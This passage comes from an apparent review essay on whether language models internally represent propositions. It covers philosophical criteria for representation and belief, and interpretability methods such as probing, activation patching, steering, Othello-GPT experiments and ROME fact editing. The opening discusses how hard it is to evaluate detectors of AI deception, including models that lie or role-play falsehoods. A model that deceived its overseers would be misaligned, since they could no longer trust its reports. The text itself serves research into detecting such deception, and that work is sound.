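By 2025 much of this work had shifted to detecting deception, where the same problem arises. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith and two colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack reliable examples to test a detector on. To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to know what the model believed when it produced the statement. A prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may still be honest. A model that tells falsehoods in a fictional scenario may merely be playing a role. Smith and colleagues think it is difficult at best to establish what current models believe, and that the facts may not settle the question.

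If they are right, better probes won't be enough to test clause (a), since nobody will know which reading is correct. Training a chosen falsehood into a model and then probing for it avoids part of this difficulty, because the researchers at least know what they tried to teach. Chalmers proposes the much more ambitious goal of "thought logging", which means recording all of an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He describes it as a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible.

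### Criteria for representing something

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that an internal state represents a proposition, so philosophers have proposed further conditions. The oldest proposal discussed here comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They say everyday psychology assumes that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call this assumption propositional modularity.

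Discreteness means that a person can gain or lose a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also have no effect on a particular occasion, even when it is relevant. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and according to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which one did.

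The stored-fact program satisfies these conditions, because a programmer can delete one line or trace which lines a search used. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if certain neural networks were correct models of human memory, beliefs would not exist. They took no position on whether the networks were correct. They expected some critics to accept the argument and conclude that the networks must be wrong.

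Networks are a hard case for discreteness because the same weights can store several facts. Suppose a tiny network scores things for whiteness by multiplying their two features by the weights 3 and 1 and adding the results. Snow has the features (1, 1) and scores 4, milk has (1, −1) and scores 2, and any score above 1 counts as white. Changing either weight alone changes both scores. But lowering both weights by 2 reduces snow's score to 0 and leaves milk's at 2. The network then stops classifying snow as white but still classifies milk as white, even though neither weight is used only for snow.

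So a fact can be functionally discrete without being stored in a separate place. But if the network also has to store chalk, with the features (1, 0), no change to the network can alter snow's score without also altering milk's or chalk's. How discrete a network's beliefs are may therefore depend on how many facts share its weights.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks how to test three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding does not require discreteness, and she regards the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

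In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. This misrepresentation would explain the failure, while the information in the model's internal states and its use of that information help explain why such a model usually succeeds. If the researcher is right, changing the internal state so that later layers treat the word as a noun should correct the classification.

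Her conditions are relative to a task, which can make them too easy to meet. Suppose a model has to judge whether statements without negations are true, and relies on an internal state that tracks how often the names in them occur together. This state carries information about truth, and the model uses it. It can also be wrong, as when it leads the model to classify "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. It therefore meets all three conditions for representing truth on this task, though it would be useless for judging statements that contain "not".

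Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to this dependence on a task. Having a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
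- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but not that they are necessary. The last condition excludes many cases. For example, a map also carries information about which ink the printers had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does is related to ink.

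Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, even if it is unsuccessful. Someone who always aligns the map's compass backwards will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. A map that shows only the highways correctly will still serve a driver who stays on them. For these reasons, Yetman does not use correct representation to explain success or misrepresentation to explain failure, and leaves out Harding's third condition. This is helpful for thinking about dishonest models, because a model that kept track of the truth in order to lie would count as representing it.

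The information condition is a problem for stored facts. Yetman defines it by mutual information, I(R,z) = H(R) − H(R|z), where H(R) measures how unpredictable the state R is, and H(R|z) measures how unpredictable R remains when the feature z is known. If R is on for half of all prompts and always matches z, it carries one bit of information about z. But the line color(snow,white) never changes while the stored-fact program runs, so H(R) is zero and the line carries no information about any feature.

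The clearest example of a stored proposition does not meet the condition, taken literally. One could instead compare different systems. If the programmer had believed that snow was green, the line would have been different, and a language model trained on text about green snow would have had different weights. Mutual information is easier to apply to activations, which change with every prompt, than to the standing beliefs that mainly concerned Smith.

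Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria specifically for belief. They ask for four things, all of which come in degrees.

- **Accuracy:** the readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" would be unsuitable as a test, because experts disagree about it.
- **Coherence:** a statement and its denial should get opposite readings, and two phrasings of the same claim should get the same one. The key should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
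- **Uniformity:** one key should work across subjects, for cities as well as for the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it determines its output.

Accuracy is the most surprising of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, since beliefs can be false. They defend it by arguing that true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. A model trained entirely on falsehoods is a hard case, because it might have consistent representations that guide everything it does and still fail this criterion. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They thought this would be much harder to test, but that it might suit models trained on specially prepared data.

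They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that used a different code for each subject would still track the truth in a sense, but people would find it hard to read. Failing this criterion therefore reflects the limits of the available methods as much as the properties of the model.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it relies on the representation. Usually, though, nobody can predict what a changed belief should do without knowing more about how the model produces its output, since true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

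### What the criteria do to Smith's two clauses

All four proposals include conditions on effects as well as on what observers can read.

| Proposal | What an observer must be able to read | What effects the state must have |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey and colleagues | Discrete states with meanings | They help cause other beliefs and behaviour |
| Harding | Information about a property, which the state could also misrepresent | The system uses the information in its task |
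| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accurate, coherent and uniform truth values | The model relies on them as beliefs when producing output |
| Yetman | Information about a feature | It enables robust behaviour through a mechanism in which the state has a causal role |

The right-hand column contains the causal claim of clause (b). If a state must influence behaviour to represent something, then a state that a probe reads perfectly but the model doesn't use represents nothing. No experiment could then find a part that represents a proposition without influencing behaviour, so the causal claim in Smith's hypothesis becomes true by definition. Whether such parts are essential remains open, because none of the four proposals requires that the behaviour be impossible without them.

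There are good reasons for the stricter definitions. Harding observes that people in machine learning call any intermediate activation a representation, a use of the word that explains nothing about behaviour. Yetman adds that almost everything carries some information about almost everything else.

Smith's wording nevertheless keeps the two clauses separate, since observers can read a part of a system as a proposition even if that part has no effect on behaviour. Under this wording, the properties that Ravichander's and Elazar's teams studied matter to the hypothesis because they show that a state can be readable without the network relying on it. Reports are clearer if they state separately whether a state is readable and whether the network relies on it. Anyone who prefers a stricter definition of representation can still combine the two findings.

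### Whether belief needs representations at all

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give the main defence of representations in language models in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They survey existing theories of representation rather than propose a definition, and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. In their view, the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection through training.

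Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. "This square is black" is a simple proposition, so the probes detected more than a topic.

Sceptics reply that such models only predict the next word, and so don't represent propositions. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of training with the way a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. Millière and Buckner call the sceptics' inference the "redescription fallacy". Training a model to predict the next word therefore doesn't rule out its representing propositions, but only evidence about trained models can show that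 they do.

Even Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs. On nearly every theory, believing something also involves dispositions to act, and they find the evidence about models' dispositions inconclusive. The crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them.

The case is easier to make for language agents, systems that combine a language model with a written memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that they meet a standard for belief associated with Jerry Fodor. The sentences in memory can be true or false, and they directly affect what the agent does. They also satisfy clause (a) without a probe. But they guide the agent only because a language model can interpret them, and the model's own knowledge is still in its weights.

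Interpretationists hold that a belief is part of the pattern that makes best sense of someone's behaviour, so belief doesn't require any particular internal structure. Chalmers distinguishes Donald Davidson's version, in which the interpreter knows only the person's behaviour, from David Lewis's, in which the interpreter may use every physical fact about the person. On Davidson's view, a language model could believe that snow is white even if no part of it represented this. Such a model would be a counterexample to Smith's universal claim if it also counted as intelligent.

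Everyday life gives this view some support, since people understood one another's beliefs long before anyone could examine a brain. The view is harder to apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that one can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by asking her to choose one and offering her a dollar if it is true. A model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Its behaviour consists almost entirely of text, but researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the model's internal states, though they accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations.

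Tacit knowledge lies between these positions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Martin Davies, who distinguished three ways of knowing a rule. A system with explicit knowledge stores the rule and consults it. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule describes, whatever happens inside. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to one about pupils, and we cannot tell from its successes alone which it relies on. A system with tacit knowledge does not state the rule anywhere, but an internal structure corresponding to the rule guides its behaviour.

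One of Davies's conditions is causal systematicity, meaning that answers following a single rule have a common cause. If three separate lines of code print "green" for grass, hedges and moss, the answers conform to the rule that vegetation is green but have no common cause. Davies also required that the common cause have a meaning, so a shared printing routine would not be enough. He denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can, and cites experiments on editing facts as preliminary evidence that some do.

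Critics doubt that speakers know the rules of syntax they follow, because a speaker can follow a rule without having the concepts to state it. Knowing the capital of France, by contrast, seems to require some concept of France. The objection is weaker against Smith's hypothesis, because AI researchers use "knowledge" loosely.

How tacit knowledge bears on the hypothesis depends on why nobody can simply read it. Budding allows for two possibilities. Finding the rule may take a lot of work with the right tools. Clause (a) could then still hold, if a reading that takes so much effort counts as natural. Or the structure might have no meaningful description even in principle. It would then meet clause (b), because it causes the behaviour that shows the knowledge, but not clause (a), because observers could not read it as a proposition.

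## How to show that a representation causes behaviour

To test whether a model relies on the information that a probe finds, researchers change the model's activations during a run and compare the output with that of an unaltered run. Neural networks suit such experiments far better than brains do, because a researcher can run the same prompt repeatedly and change only a few activations out of thousands.

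### Three ways to alter activations

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component, such as one layer's output at one token. The researcher replaces the component's activations with zeros, or with their average over many other prompts, and then runs the later layers. If the answer gets worse, the component was contributing something, though the result doesn't show what.

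Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with its activations from a second prompt. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to look for where a model represents whether a statement is true. Their first prompt contains two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The second prompt has Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the last statement true. The experiment goes as follows.

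1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but at one layer and one token overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record how far the output has moved from FALSE towards TRUE.
4. Repeat this for every layer and token.

Steering, finally, means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations:

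h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations, v for the direction, and α for how far to push the activations in that direction. One way to get v is to average the activations over many true statements and subtract the average over many false ones. Researchers can then steer with the same v on prompts about other subjects to test whether it has the same effect there.

### Measuring an effect

Let Y(x) be the probability that the model answers TRUE to prompt x. Call the Chicago prompt x and the Toronto prompt x′, and let M be the component under study. Y(x; M ← M(x′)) is the probability of TRUE when the model runs on the Chicago prompt with M's activations copied from the Toronto run. Then:

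- Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)
- Indirect effect through M = Y(x; M ← M(x′)) − Y(x)

The total effect is how much changing the prompt changes the answer, and the indirect effect is how much it changes the answer through M. The normalised indirect effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the patch changes the answer as much as changing the whole prompt does.

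The following probabilities are invented. In this imaginary model, only two components, A and B, respond to the name of the city.

| A's activations come from | B's activations come from | Probability of TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago run | Chicago run | 0.10 |
| Toronto run | Chicago run | 0.70 |
| Chicago run | Toronto run | 0.85 |
| Toronto run | Toronto run | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Copying A from the Toronto run into the Chicago run raises the probability to 0.70, so A's indirect effect is 0.60, or 0.75 when divided by the total effect. A appears to account for three quarters of the effect when patched in this direction, but much less in the opposite direction. Copying A's Chicago activations into the Toronto run lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.85, because B still supports the right answer.

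B's indirect effect is 0.75. The two indirect effects therefore add up to 1.35, well above the total effect, so they are not shares of it. Putting the Chicago activations of both components into the Toronto run brings the probability down to 0.10. The model needs at least one of the two components, and either one is enough.

### What each design supports

In the example, patching A into the Chicago run tests sufficiency, or whether changing this component is enough to change the answer. Removing A, or patching it in the opposite direction, bears on necessity. Neither test shows what A represents. To show that, the researcher has to replace one content with another and predict the new answer from what she believes A represents.

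*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence of one type isn't enough to justify a claim of the next type. The table applies the scheme to the designs described so far.

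| Design | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a probe | People can read the information off the activations | Whether the model uses it |
| Patching from another run, or steering | This change is enough to shift the output on the tested prompts | Whether other components could do the same, and what the component means |
| Removing, or patching in the opposite direction | The output depends on the component, given what replaced it | What information the component carried |
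| Swapping one content for another, with a prediction | The effect fits the content that people read off | Whether it also fits on other prompts and tasks |

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, that on this very prompt the output would have been different without the component. They hold that such a claim needs a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. This requirement is reasonable because a researcher can rerun the prompt without the component in several ways. Replacing its activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt may give three different results, and it also matters whether other components can respond to the change.

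Researchers often claim more than their methods support. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as overstated, for instance when a paper describes a successful patch as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. The figure is rough because they judged a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which people use loosely. They attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to the findings.

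### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the small network that learned to predict Othello moves, gives one of the clearest examples of a readable structure that also affects behaviour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, after which its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that start with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

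A legal move in Othello must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose it is Black's turn, A4 is empty, B4 holds a white disc and C4 holds a black one. Black may play A4 because it traps the disc on B4. If C4 were white and D4 empty, A4 would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another direction.

Li and colleagues made changes of this sort inside the network while leaving its input, the list of moves, as it was. They adjusted the activations in small steps:

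x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activations and L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted. They stopped when the probe reported the altered board. They did this at the last move in the list, starting at the fourth layer and continuing through every later one. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error.

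Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors after the intervention. Without it, the predictions would have contained 2.68 errors by the same standard. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible boards are the stronger evidence, because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which others would have had no basis for predicting moves on them. The intervention changed the output to the moves that a reader of the altered board would predict.

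These researchers needed a nonlinear probe because linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the errors to the labels used for the probes. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes that sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right more than 99% of the time in the later layers, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". So whether observers "naturally" read a part of the network as a proposition can depend on which description they try first.

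The better key also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction made the network treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors, against 2.73 with no intervention.

The represented board explains only part of what the network does. If the network always worked out the legal moves from the board, it should finish computing the board in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found that it finished the moves first. Altering the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the board still affected the predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to make a prediction. Near the end, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder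 method may be enough. The represented board is a cause of the predictions, but nobody has shown that it is essential to them, even in a network this small.

### Pushing statements from false to true

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello, whereas Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2, a family of general language models from Meta. In the version with 13 billion weights, their patching experiment found three groups of activations that influenced the model's answer about Chicago. One lay over the city's name and probably represents the city. Another, late in the network, already contained the answer. The third lay between them, over the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model seems to collect information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark guessed that this group represents whether the statement is true.

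The researchers tested the guess by steering the model. They derived directions from statements about which city is in which country, and applied them to statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." They added each direction to false statements and subtracted it from true ones, scaling it so that adding it would turn the average false statement in the original data into the average true one. The numbers below are normalised indirect effects, so 1 means the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as it labels genuine ones.

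| Source of the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The same statements, difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two directions come from probes that classify the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model one direction is about twice as effective as the other. Training an ordinary linear probe finds the direction that best separates the training examples, which can differ from the direction the model uses.

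The bottom row is a problem for the claim that the direction means "true". Its probe was trained on text that states no facts, half of it ending in the most likely next token and half in the hundredth most likely. The probe is poor at telling true statements from false ones, but steering with its direction still changed the verdicts a lot. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. They point out that truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements. For negated statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'goat'", the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention on those would much better distinguish the effect of truth from that of probability.

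According to Joshi and colleagues, steering identifies a "control handle", but this alone doesn't show that the model represents the concept the handle is named after. Success on new subjects is evidence that it does, and here a direction found with statements about cities also worked on statements about vocabulary. But the experiment measured only how the model labelled statements. If the model really took "fruta" to mean "goat", it should also make that mistake when translating a menu, for example, and the experiment didn't test this.

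There is some independent reason to expect models to track truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such data, the truth of the text so far helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, and much later developed a direction that separated true from false and improved its predictions. Such a direction could therefore arise because it is useful for prediction, though real training data are far messier.

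### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The truth experiments change whether a model treats a statement in the prompt as true. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead changed a model's representation of Texas in a task where neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by their employer, Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

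To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million artificial units called features. Few features are active at once, and people can often name what the active ones have in common. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", made the answer "Austin" more likely. These results described only the copy, so the researchers intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

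The researchers next ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified a set of features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the features mean what their labels suggest, because the researchers had fixed the labels beforehand and the labels predict this particular answer.

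Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so the Texas features are not the only cause of the answer. Replacing those features with ones for places that aren't US states took a stronger intervention. The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The Dallas experiment proves that a model can work this way, but not how often models do.

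### Information that some tasks use and others don't

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran swaps on a larger scale and tested the objection that the California features may themselves encode "Sacramento". Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding a little of that direction to a layer's activations makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to produce the token immediately or later. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how strongly each one's direction is present, exchange the two values, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged.

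Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude models have to get from webs to spiders to 8. Swapping the "spider" direction inside the model for the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "ant" direction worked only by bringing in some "6", so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number.

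The researchers also tested whether a single change has the right consequences in different tasks, as the line about vegetation did in the stored-fact program. They made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected.

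Most of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built a second set of directions without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same middle step. They split each direction into a part that the lens could account for, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens's part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens's part at its original value, the remainder's rate fell to 6%.

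Their experiment with Spanish passages is the most instructive for Smith's hypothesis. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or report whether the text switched to another language partway through. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". After the swap, the model identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle. The same pattern held across eight passages.

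A causal claim therefore has to name the behaviour. The readable representation of "Spanish" helps to produce the model's statements about the language, while the model's Spanish prose depends on information held in some other form. The paper compares this division to global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which a few contents at a time become available to many processes while most processing goes on without them. The results do not depend on this comparison. The lens used to obtain them covers only concepts expressible as single tokens, and it picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. This method builds in some link between the representations and what the model reports, so the results on unstated middle steps are stronger evidence.

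### How interventions mislead

An intervention can push a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Replacing activations with zeros can have this effect, and so can steering with a large α. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which goes further than removing them. Copying activations from a real run is safer, though a patch can still produce a combination of activations that no prompt would.

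Researchers can also test whether an effect comes from general damage to the model by applying other disturbances of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions that the lens showed to be most active while models described their own experience. The descriptions became flatter and more mechanical, but control disturbances of matching size left them nearly unchanged.

A different error arises when other parts of a network compensate for the change, as the spare line about grass did in the stored-fact program. Li and colleagues flipped a disc on C4 at one layer of Othello-GPT, but a probe on the next layer found the original colour again, so they repeated the change at every later layer. Nanda and colleagues also had to intervene on several layers. They suggest that later layers may still be using information that earlier layers produced before the intervention, or that the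 network may repair itself, as researchers have reported for other language models.

Researchers can remedy this by holding the change in place across layers, or by also disabling the suspected backups, as with A and B in the invented example. However, each additional value they fix takes the network further from its normal operation.

Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. Some patches copy only part of a component's activations, such as the part along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output exactly as expected by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

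Patching a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose activation h₁ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Activation h₂ is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but raising it would make later layers favour TRUE. The model normally computes its answers elsewhere. A researcher chooses the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, and copies the component along it from a true statement's run, (1, 0), into a false statement's run, (−1, 0). This raises the sum of the two activations from −1 to 1 by adding 1 to each, so the result is (0, 1). Because h₂ is now 1, the model answers TRUE.

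The researcher would be wrong to conclude that she had found where the model represents truth, because on ordinary prompts h₁ has no effect and h₂ carries no information. She can detect this mistake by copying both numbers, which gives (1, 0) and changes nothing. A partial patch that has a larger effect than the complete one should make her suspicious. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that patching must be supported by further evidence to show that a direction is the one the model uses.

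### What is active and what is stored

Swapping Texas for California changed which state the model was working with. It did not change the model's weights or the stored facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, so the next time someone asks about Dallas, the model will answer "Austin". The answer "Sacramento" shows that the model also has information about California's capital, but not where or in what form. Similarly, the experiments on Othello-GPT changed the position of the discs but not the rules of the game.

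Smith's hypothesis is mainly about standing beliefs, such as the one about warm-blooded dinosaurs. To show that such a belief causes behaviour, researchers have to change the weights so that the proposition is different in every later run, and see which answers change.

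## Finding and editing facts stored in a network's weights

In the stored-fact program, the answer about snow depends on a single line, which is the ingredient in Smith's sense. When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer must also depend on something in its weights, since the prompt doesn't mention the city. To find out whether this is also a single ingredient, researchers have tried locating the weights responsible and rewriting them.

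### Feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two parts: attention, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the activations they receive. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as a memory:

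FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x stands for the activations at one token, K and V are matrices of weights, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key, kᵢ, which the layer compares with x. The better x matches kᵢ, the more the layer adds of the corresponding value, vᵢ, a row of V.

To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the texts for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to subject matter, such as television shows. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of values most strongly promoted the word that came next in the text that activated their key most, compared with 0.0004%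 by chance.

People can interpret these memories, but the interpretations are seldom propositions. "Text that ends with a time range", for example, describes a kind of input and makes no claim about the world. The memories also rarely act alone. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared such memories with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into readable units. Even if every memory were readable, a fact that depends on hundreds of them would not be stored as a single explicit statement, as it would be in Prolog.

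### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the model's input and then restores its internal activations one place at a time.

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
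2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer identify the subject properly, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring the saved activations at one token and one layer. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.
4. Do this for every token and layer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, recovered much of this loss, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. Less expectedly, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped, with layer 15 recovering 8.7 points on average. Feed-forward outputs contributed more to this recovery than attention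 did, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then restored activations in the lower layers while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their damaged values. The restoration no longer helped, so its earlier effect had depended on those feed-forward layers. They inferred that middle feed-forward layers receive activations that identify a subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

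Tracing changes only activations, so to test their hypothesis about storage, the researchers had to change the weights.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer. It treats W as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. Here, a key is the whole list of numbers that enters W at the last token of a subject's name.

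To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first obtain its key, k\*, by averaging over several texts that end with the name. Next, they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The search penalises values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. Finally, they calculate a new matrix that turns k\* into v\* exactly and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible:

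Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is what must be added to the current output, Wk\*, to produce v\*. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys k in a sample of ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the change along directions common in other subjects' keys. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

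This invented example uses a two-by-two matrix, W. Its first output number counts towards "Seattle" and its second towards "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 1). The sample of text mentions Pike Place Market, with the key (1, 0), four times, and Smith Tower, with the key (0, 1), once. All three are in Seattle, so W = [1 1; 0 0], where the semicolon separates the rows.

1. The sample gives C = [4 0; 0 1], so C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1) and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 1.25.
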